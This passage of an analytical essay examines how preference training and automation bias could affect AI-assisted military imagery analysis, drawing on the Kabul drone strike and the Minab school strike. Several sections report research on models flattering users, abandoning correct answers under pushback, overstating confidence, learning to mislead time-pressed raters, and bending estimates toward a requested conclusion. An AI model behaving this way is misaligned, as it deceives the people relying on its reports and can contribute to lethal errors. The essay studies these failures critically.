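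| What the video showed | What analysts or officials inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a suspect compound | The driver is meeting Islamic State planners | Ahmadi is collecting a laptop from his employer's home |
| The car makes many stops on an "erratic route" | The driver is avoiding cameras | He is taking colleagues to and from work |
| Men load containers into the boot | The containers hold explosives | They hold water for his family |
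| Someone shuts the courtyard gate behind the car | That person belongs to the plot | The car has arrived at the family's house |

The video also showed signs of an ordinary working day. The car spent hours at the aid organisation's office, men took bags and jugs out of the boot as well as putting them in, and Ahmadi dropped off his passengers one at a time before driving home. This did not rule out an attack, but it was at least as consistent with a commute. Said concluded that confirmation bias, errors in carrying out the strike and breakdowns in communication had together led to the deaths.

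The description of the car was weak evidence because the Corolla is widely considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. If one car in ten in Kabul had matched the description, a match would have raised the chance that a given car was the bomber's from, say, 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Said told reporters that US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for. The stop at the compound was a much better reason for suspicion. Rockets hit the airport the next day, and the military investigation placed their launch about 200 metres from the compound. The intelligence about the area was therefore probably correct, which may have made the mistake about the car easier to make.

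McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, since the team had checked the car's movements against intelligence for eight hours. According to Just Security, Said thought the schedule had made it hard to do the careful analysis that would have caught the mistake. They could both be right, because the team had plenty of time to observe, but extra hours of video add little if viewers interpret each new scene in light of the first. Nobody appears to have been assigned to argue that Ahmadi was on his way to work.

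The team also failed to see who was in the courtyard. It reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. Said's review found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before launch, but he doubted that anyone watching live would have noticed. "You have to be looking for it", the NZ Herald quoted him as saying. His reviewers knew that children had died, so had reason to look for one, whereas the team was watching for an attacker. Khan reports that children were also visible from a separate CIA drone, possibly in the car, moments before impact.

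Analysts corrected this mistake quickly. Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team had learned that the video showed possible civilian casualties, and within three hours analysts reviewing it frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead. But the belief that the team had hit a bomber lasted much longer. That day U.S. Central Command said it knew the strike had disrupted an imminent attack, and pointed to powerful explosions after the missile hit. According to later analysis, a propane tank behind the car most likely caused them. Like the coloured smoke that Haun saw over the barn at Viti, the explosions had seemed to confirm the target. Officials admitted on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake, a week after journalists had published their own account of Ahmadi's day.

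A developer collecting preference pairs that afternoon might have asked the team to choose between "men load explosives into the car" and "men load containers, contents not visible". The team would probably have chosen the first, and a developer who waited until evening for a verified outcome would have recorded the explosions as proof that the team was right. For a pair about the courtyard, waiting three hours would have been enough to change the preferred answer from "two adult men" to one that mentioned children. Reviewing the video frame by frame could reveal a child but not the contents of the containers.

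## Whether preference training copies or enlarges analysts' errors

A model trained on the choices analysts would probably have made about Al Musayyib or the car in Kabul might repeat their mistakes less often than they did, as often, or more often. That depends on whether the analysts err in the same direction and on how strongly the developer optimises. The evidence comes from mathematics and from tests of general-purpose models, mostly on text questions and everyday or medical pictures. None of these studies used imagery analysts' choices.

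### Random and shared error

Suppose Report B is the better report on the clearing, and careful analysts choose it 80% of the time. If a random one in five of their clicks records the report they didn't intend, B's recorded share falls to 68% and its reward advantage shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but B still ranks higher. With 100 recorded choices, chance could put the share between about 59% and 77%, while 10,000 choices narrow the range to between 67% and 69%. Random error weakens the signal, but a developer can still find the right ranking by collecting more choices.

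More data doesn't correct an error that analysts share. If the vehicles are transporters but 70% of analysts choose Report A because they expect launchers, 10,000 choices will show a preference for Report A of almost exactly 70%, which only makes the developer more certain of a mistaken preference.

Even a modest overlap between raters' errors reduces the value of a large group. If $n$ analysts judge the same pair and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their choices carry as much information as

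$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 analysts are worth about nine, and no number of analysts would be worth more than ten.

Working conditions could be one source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes what raters reward. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) A state common among raters while the developer collects data can shift the overall preference even if the raters never influence one another. If the same conditions affect many raters at once, their errors also become correlated.

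Suppose analysts choose Report A over Report B 40% of the time in ordinary weeks but 80% of the time in the weeks after an attack on their own troops. If half the pairs come from each period, A is chosen 60% of the time overall and becomes the preferred report, although analysts prefer B in ordinary weeks. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal this shift. Two analysts would agree on 52% of choices in ordinary weeks and 68% after the attack, so the choices made under stress would look more reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. They note that most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less from preference ranking.

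### When training enlarges a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a behaviour more common. It does so when, among the answers the starting model would write, those that show the behaviour earn higher rewards than those that don't. For two possible answers, the standard solution for preference training becomes

$$\text{trained odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \exp\left(\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

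where the odds are the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose the starting model writes Report A 40% of the time and Report B 60%, and analysts choose Report A over Report B 70% of the time. The reward gap is again 0.85.

| β as a penalty | β in the paper | How often the trained model writes Report A |
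|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 89% |
| 1/5 | 5 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model writes Report A at a rate between its rate before preference training and the rate at which the analysts choose it. At β = 1/3, it writes Report A more often than the analysts choose it, and at β = 1/5, the 30 analysts in 100 who disagreed have almost no influence on what it writes. Shanker and colleagues used an even lower β, 0.1, on civilian overhead images. The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training only approximates these results.

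If the vehicles are launchers, training has enlarged a correct judgement. The same arithmetic that spreads a shared error also spreads shared skill.

Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little to amplify when the starting model is already confident in its own answer. A model that writes Report A only 1% of the time would write it about 2% of the time after training at β = 1, but 41% of the time at β = 1/5. A good starting model therefore gives limited protection against strong optimisation.

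A real model can write thousands of different drafts, and their average reward can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten of the drafts that assert "launchers" score 0.5 below the hedged drafts, while the other tenth, which are very well written, score 1 above the hedged drafts. Drafts that assert "launchers" then score lower on average, and training at β = 1 cuts their share from 40% to 35%. At β = 1/3, however, the few high-scoring drafts become so much more common that the share rises to 60%. A developer who finds no problem after gentle training could therefore still create one by optimising harder.

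Under gentle training, a few emphatic rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, because the learned reward depends on the average log odds across pairs. Analysts might choose the assertive draft 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the clearing is plainly empty. The average is then slightly negative, so the learned reward favours hedged drafts even though analysts leaned towards the assertive draft in most pairs.

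### Agreeing with the person who asks

Shapira and colleagues applied their result to sycophancy. They took factual questions with known answers and either added a hint of a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X", or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

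They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed with the mistake more often on questions where endorsing the mistake had scored higher, and less often on the others. The reward models therefore favoured true answers on most questions, which counts in favour of preference training. But a version of the model with full preference training agreed with mistakes more often overall than the version before it.

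An analyst's question can also contain a belief. "Which unit do these launchers belong to?" presupposes that there are launchers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the same mistaken belief. The edits and choices that analysts make while working on their own questions are the cheapest feedback to collect, but if the conjecture is right, they would be especially prone to the bias.

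The paper proposes a penalty for agreement, which a developer would subtract from the reward:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With only two answers, the smallest penalty that prevents amplification equals the reward gap. If the prompt wrongly implied launchers and we subtracted 0.85 from Report A's reward, the model would still write Report A 40% of the time, whatever the value of β. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one changes the trained model least. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model started with.

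They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. The penalty is harder to use with imagery because it applies only to agreement with false beliefs, and nobody may know what is under the netting. A developer who penalised all agreement would teach the model to contradict analysts who are right. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found a similar problem when a vision-language model was fine-tuned against sycophancy. The fine-tuning reduced sycophancy but also made the model less willing to accept correct suggestions from users. The penalty also relies on software to recognise agreement, and a model could learn to avoid detection with phrases such as "launcher-type vehicles".

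### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training may add little sycophancy to a model that is already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They measured how often each version gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how often it flattered the user when giving advice.

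Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Each model's score was then already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model, Tülu 3, echoed opinions more often after preference training (92.0%, up from 84.8%) but gave up correct answers less often (45.1%, down from 50.9%).

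This is the best evidence against blaming raters for sycophancy, though it doesn't rule out their influence. In all three models' preference data, the winning answers scored higher for sycophancy than the losing ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. Much of the instruction data was also written by other AI systems that had been through preference training. Raters' habits may therefore have entered at that earlier stage, but Yang and colleagues could not trace whether this happened.

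Their results are also compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because overall agreement may barely change if training increases it on a third of questions and reduces it on the rest. For an imagery model, the finding makes old reports as important as preference pairs, because a developer would probably begin by training the model to imitate those reports. If analysts had treated a tanker as a sign of chemical weapons in hundreds of them, the model would learn that habit before any analyst had compared two drafts.

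### Sycophancy about pictures

Vision-language models also defer to users who contradict the evidence in an image. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model had first answered correctly, then added a user's wrong answer. The user either asserted the answer, expressed a belief or strong conviction, claimed authority, or said that other people agreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

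| Model | Simple assertion, in the question | Average of all five, in the question | Average of all five, after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 | 53% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% |

When the question contained the wrong answer, a simple assertion had more effect than a claim of authority on every model, and strong conviction had the least effect on all but one. An analyst might therefore influence a model by mentioning "the six launchers" in passing.

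The models' reasoning often changed along with their answers. When the researchers restored the reasoning a model had written before the user intervened, 79% of its sycophantic answers to the maths problems became correct again. An analyst who checks a model's conclusion against its reasoning may therefore be relying on reasoning that has already shifted towards the analyst's own view.

None of these pictures were overhead images, and the study doesn't show which stage of training caused the behaviour. Estimates in this area can also change a great deal. *To See or To Please* (2026) cut its figure for "visual sycophancy" from 75.9% to 28.1% of cases because it had wrongly included many of the models' refusals to answer about a blank image.

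### Confident wording

Reward models can score an answer higher just because it states more confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and one with a score of 0 to 3. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair.

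Training with such a reward model had mixed effects on calibration. When the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary prompts, its calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, probably in part because it answered more questions correctly. In another run, a quarter of the single-question prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward high scores. Calibration error was then higher than before training in nine of the twelve comparisons. Training a model to put percentages in imagery reports would carry the same risk.

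Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to score the winning answer in each pair higher when it was stated with high confidence, and the losing answer higher when it was stated with low confidence. This requires no verified outcomes, but it assumes that the raters chose correctly. If the Kabul team had picked "men load explosives into the car", the corrected reward model would have given a higher score to a more confident version of that sentence. Rewards based on outcomes avoid this error, though *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that the choice of scoring rule can also make a model more or less overconfident.

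More recent open models are overconfident too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models released in 2024 and 2025 with their versions from before instruction tuning and preference training. Together, those stages raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of instruction tuning.

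The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented in the user's message. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. This finding can coexist with sycophancy because the researchers asked the models to rate an answer, not to choose between their own view and the user's. An imagery model could be overconfident in its first draft and still abandon it when an analyst objects.

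### When expectations override the image

A model can also describe what usually appears in a scene instead of what the image shows. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs that showed a dining table but lacked something that often goes with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The models frequently reported the missing item. In the same way, an imagery model could add a command vehicle to its description of a row of launchers because reports often mention them together.

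Saini and colleagues attribute this to training that forces image embeddings to resemble text embeddings, which obscures some visual detail. Removing the directions most associated with text reduced invented objects by more than half on average. They also tried the method in further training on VRSBench, a collection of captioned overhead images. One model's caption quality score was 74.7 with the method and 72.3 with ordinary training. The gain is small, and the score covers the whole caption, not just invented objects.

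Poor images make the problem worse. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradicted their expectations, and the models often answered from expectation. Blurring the images made the models rely on them even less. Haze over the clearing could therefore make a model more likely to report launchers if it expected to find them there. Strengthening the parts of the network that carry visual evidence into the answer corrected only 12–33% of the cases where expectation had overridden the image.

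A model can detect the right evidence and still not use it. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models were less accurate when the text created a very strong expectation, even in cases where they had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence.

A model can side with the text over the image even if it gives images more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, predict models' answers by combining prior beliefs with evidence from the text and the image, each with its own weight. Suppose the image of the clearing favours transporters by 2 to 1, a text report favours launchers by 9 to 1, and the model has no prior preference. Even if the model gives the image one and a half times as much weight as the text, it will give launchers a probability of about 76%, because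 the text is much stronger evidence. This answer would be sensible if the report deserved such trust.

Preference pairs may do little to correct these errors if the two drafts differ only in their text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P2-DPO* that such pairs give a weak training signal to the parts of the model that process images, because both answers draw on much the same visual evidence. They instead had a model produce pairs from altered images. In one kind of pair, the winning answer came from the image with an enlarged crop of the important area, and the losing answer came from the image with that area partly erased.

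Zhang and colleagues report less invented content with their method than with strong methods that rely on human feedback. This is good evidence that preference training need not make models less faithful to images. But no human raters took part, so the result supports the training method and not the use of raters' judgement. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that many methods are also limited because they give a single reward to a whole answer, although the invented part may be small. If a report correctly describes six vehicles but invents a set of tyre tracks, a low score for the whole report also discourages the correct count.

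### Persuasive answers and wanted conclusions

Raters with little time may reward a model for seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. After preference training, raters approved the model's answers more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. In one experiment, raters accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

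That experiment is now weak evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. However, they do not dispute that training for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

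A person can also influence a model by revealing which conclusion would be welcome. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models the same simulated data on hospital prices after a merger, with a known price rise built in. They asked the models to determine the merger's effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that they had not. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally often shrank their estimates most when asked to show that prices had not risen.

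Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to "show" something can present its findings charitably but should not change its estimate, even though the request might reasonably sound like one for advocacy. They suggest preference training as one possible cause of such changes but do not test it, and the models they used are no longer the newest. In imagery work, an officer who asks a model to "confirm that the launchers have left" gives it a similar cue.

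### If analysts prefer caution

Imagery analysts may instead prefer Report B, because ICD 203 requires them to express uncertainty and they know they may have to defend a report that turns out to be wrong. If 70% of them chose Report B, the same formula would reduce Report A from 40% of the model's output to 22% at β = 1, and to 5% at β = 1/3. Preference training would then make the model more cautious than most of the analysts who trained it.

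Analysts can also share the error of being too cautious, as the Canadian analysts usually were in their forecasts. Suppose the evidence in the clearing supports an 85% chance of launchers, but 70% of analysts prefer a draft that gives 65%. A model that initially gave the two figures equally often would, after preference training with β = 1/3, give the lower one about 93% of the time. A commander might then wait for another satellite pass even though the evidence was strong enough to act on.

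There appear to be no published figures on which drafts analysts choose when working with imagery, or how their choices compare with what was later found on the ground. There also appear to be none on how much analysts' errors overlap, or whether their choices change after an attack or when they wrote the question themselves. Without these measurements, a developer cannot say whether training on analysts' choices would make an imagery model overconfident or overcautious.

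## Whether people check an agreeable model less

An analyst can correct a model's draft whether preference training has left the model too sure or too cautious, but only if the analyst looks for the mistake. Automation bias can prevent this in two ways. If an analyst passes on a draft that mislabels six transporters as launchers, psychologists call it a commission error. If the analyst stops looking after the six vehicles in the draft and overlooks a seventh that the model also missed, it is an omission error.

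People also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice, as when an analyst overrules a model that has correctly identified a decoy. Making analysts more suspicious may reduce the first two errors but increase the third, so an experiment that counts only one kind of error can make a poor remedy look good.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Early experiments used simple automated aids. In 1999 Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students do a simulated flying task, some with an aid that announced events on the instruments and some without. Students without the aid missed about 3% of events, while those with it missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

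The largest experiment on a task resembling imagery work tested members of the public. In a study reported in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could see a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, depending on their group, and change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore move an analyst from mild distrust to over-reliance, although Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

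Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could control which suggestions were wrong. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

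| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps reflect both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. An agency probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Much rarer errors could be harder to catch, because people would have less reason to expect them.

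Language models can mislead experts in a similar way. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and the option of reading a diagnosis from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six diagnoses. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice.

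Agarwal and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since their radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The results are compatible, because people can undervalue advice on average and still follow it when it is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter. Agarwal's team showed radiologists a probability, which they had to combine with their own view, while Dratsch and colleagues showed them a finished rating, which they could just accept. A drafted report is more like the finished rating.

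No published experiment appears to have given serving imagery analysts wrong answers from a vision-language model. The evidence comes from members of the public, students and doctors, and only the work on aircraft and medical scans used images.

### Errors that match the analyst's first guess

The researchers in these experiments did not choose errors to match what each participant already believed. A model trained on analysts' choices would tend to make errors that do match. An analyst who wrongly guesses that the objects in an image are launchers then reads "likely launchers" in the model's draft and takes this as a second opinion.

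How strongly a model's agreement supports an analyst's judgement depends on how often the model would have agreed if the analyst were wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 65% chance that the vehicles are launchers. A model developed separately from analysts' choices might report launchers for 80% of real launchers and 20% of transporters. Its agreement should raise the analyst's estimate to 88%. A model trained to match analysts' preferences might, on images that look like launchers to an analyst, report launchers for 95% of real launchers but also for 80% of transporters. Its agreement should raise the estimate to only 69%. Both models could produce the same sentence, so the analyst could not tell from the draft which increase was right.

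Analysts may also check a draft less when it matches their first guess. Suppose they recheck 80% of drafts that contradict that guess but only 20% of those that match it, and that a recheck always finds a mistake. A model that makes 10 mistakes in 100 drafts, 5 of them matching the analyst's guess, would leave an average of 5 uncorrected. A more accurate model that makes 8 mistakes, 7 of them matching, would leave 5.8.

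Several experiments support parts of this argument. In 2021 Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that when people have no information about a model's performance, they rely on it more if it agrees with them on the cases they feel sure about. Imagery analysts often lack this information too.

Agreement can also make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In a 2026 study by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, with feedback from an AI. Someone who sees 2, 4 and 6 might guess "even numbers" when the real rule is broader, and more examples of even numbers will not expose the mistake. An ordinary language model hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw examples drawn at random from the real rule discovered it five times as often.

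People also tend to like an agreeable model. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal conflicts with AI models or read advice from them. Sycophantic answers left participants more convinced that they were in the right. Participants also rated those answers higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. If analysts behave the same way, their satisfaction with a model would be poor evidence that it is helping them.

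None of these studies isolates the effect in imagery analysis. That would require comparing how often analysts catch the mistakes of two equally accurate models, one whose mistakes match the analysts' first guesses and one whose mistakes don't. No such comparison appears to have been published.

### The school at Minab

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, has become the main public case about reliance on a military AI system. The reports concern an outdated record and hurried reviews, so the case is evidence about how people rely on machines. Because the reports do not describe a model trained on analysts' preferences, or a vision-language model misreading an image, the case is not evidence about preference training.

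On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes how staff had called parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. One father drove off with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Airwars, a London research group, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

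The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between the two sites between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article that summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

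At least one American analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst flagged it in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that the analyst's discovery never became widely known and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

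Accounts conflict on the part AI played in the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor in March, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike, and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed an anomaly. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested one.

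Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school online. That is plausible if someone had set the system up to do so. But the article's claim that officials failed to recognise the changes in the imagery fits poorly with the later reports about 2019, which indicate that somebody had recognised them but the correction did not reach the database.

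Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted these recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

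Erfan adds that some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. If so, they made an omission error by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to the same account, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and staff cuts had reduced Central Command's team of such specialists from ten to one.

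Both accounts attribute the original error to people, who failed to correct an outdated record. They differ on whether Maven made people less likely to catch it. Several human reviews had already failed to correct the record, so more time might not have saved the school. However, people have less reason to look for old data if they expect the software to find it, and less chance of finding it themselves if they have only minutes.

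### What officials have confirmed

Little of this account is official. In March, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation. According to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism, a preliminary finding was that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators were also examining whether AI or other software was to blame, but officials told the newspaper that the strike would count as human error either way.

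Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified publicly that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. President Trump told reporters last summer that he didn't think the United States was responsible and that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

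EconoTimes reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike hit the school, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the possibility that they hit the school by accident during an attack on the base. This finding concerns where the missiles were aimed, and does not by itself show what the people who chose the target believed about the building or how far they relied on Maven.

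### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and strengthened its review of planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets independently.

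These changes address the reported failure directly, but they could also make people depend more on the software. This matters because the software is used on a large scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes one Pentagon official as saying that the number of users had doubled since January, and another as saying that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

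Suppose 1% of 13,000 target records are dangerously out of date, and reviewers working without warnings catch half of these 130 and miss the other 65. Now suppose the software flags 40% of the outdated records and reviewers correct every record it flags. If they stop checking the others, 78 outdated records get through, more than before. If they still catch half of those the software misses, only 39 get through. There are no public figures for how many outdated records the new checks find, or for how carefully people now review targets that raise no warning.

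Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An agency that never checks cannot know whether its changes have worked.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training people about AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Practice with a system's failures may work better than warnings about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner and two colleagues had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, though the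 practice did not entirely prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis later. An agency could let analysts practise on a model's real mistakes, including mistakes that most analysts would make themselves.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who were reading X-rays. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they became more attached to their own view without getting better at recognising bad advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make them slower, which would matter to a busy agency.

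Having analysts record a judgement first has a further weakness when the model is trained to their taste. If an analyst writes "launchers" and then sees "launchers" in the draft, the procedure has preserved the analyst's own view but has not made the model's view independent. The match might even make the analyst more confident. The remedy should help most when the model and the analyst would have made different mistakes.

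People may also dislike designs that keep them from over-relying on AI. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues compared simple explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, such as having them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who chose the interface that analysts preferred could easily reject the one that best reduced over-reliance.

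There is better evidence for having the model express uncertainty. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Intelligence reports are usually written impersonally, so they might convey doubt less well. The model must also express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and a model that has learned analysts' mistaken certainty would show little doubt in those cases.

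Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In 2025 Kim and colleagues tested 308 people with answers from language models and found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In an imagery report, a link to last month's image or to the record that gives a building's function might serve as a source. At Minab, a link to a seven-year-old image might have prompted someone to ask for a new one.

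Marking the evidence on an image does not solve the problem either. In 2024 Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray, and others saw comparable images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, the marks did not help physicians reject it. Those who saw them were correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the others.

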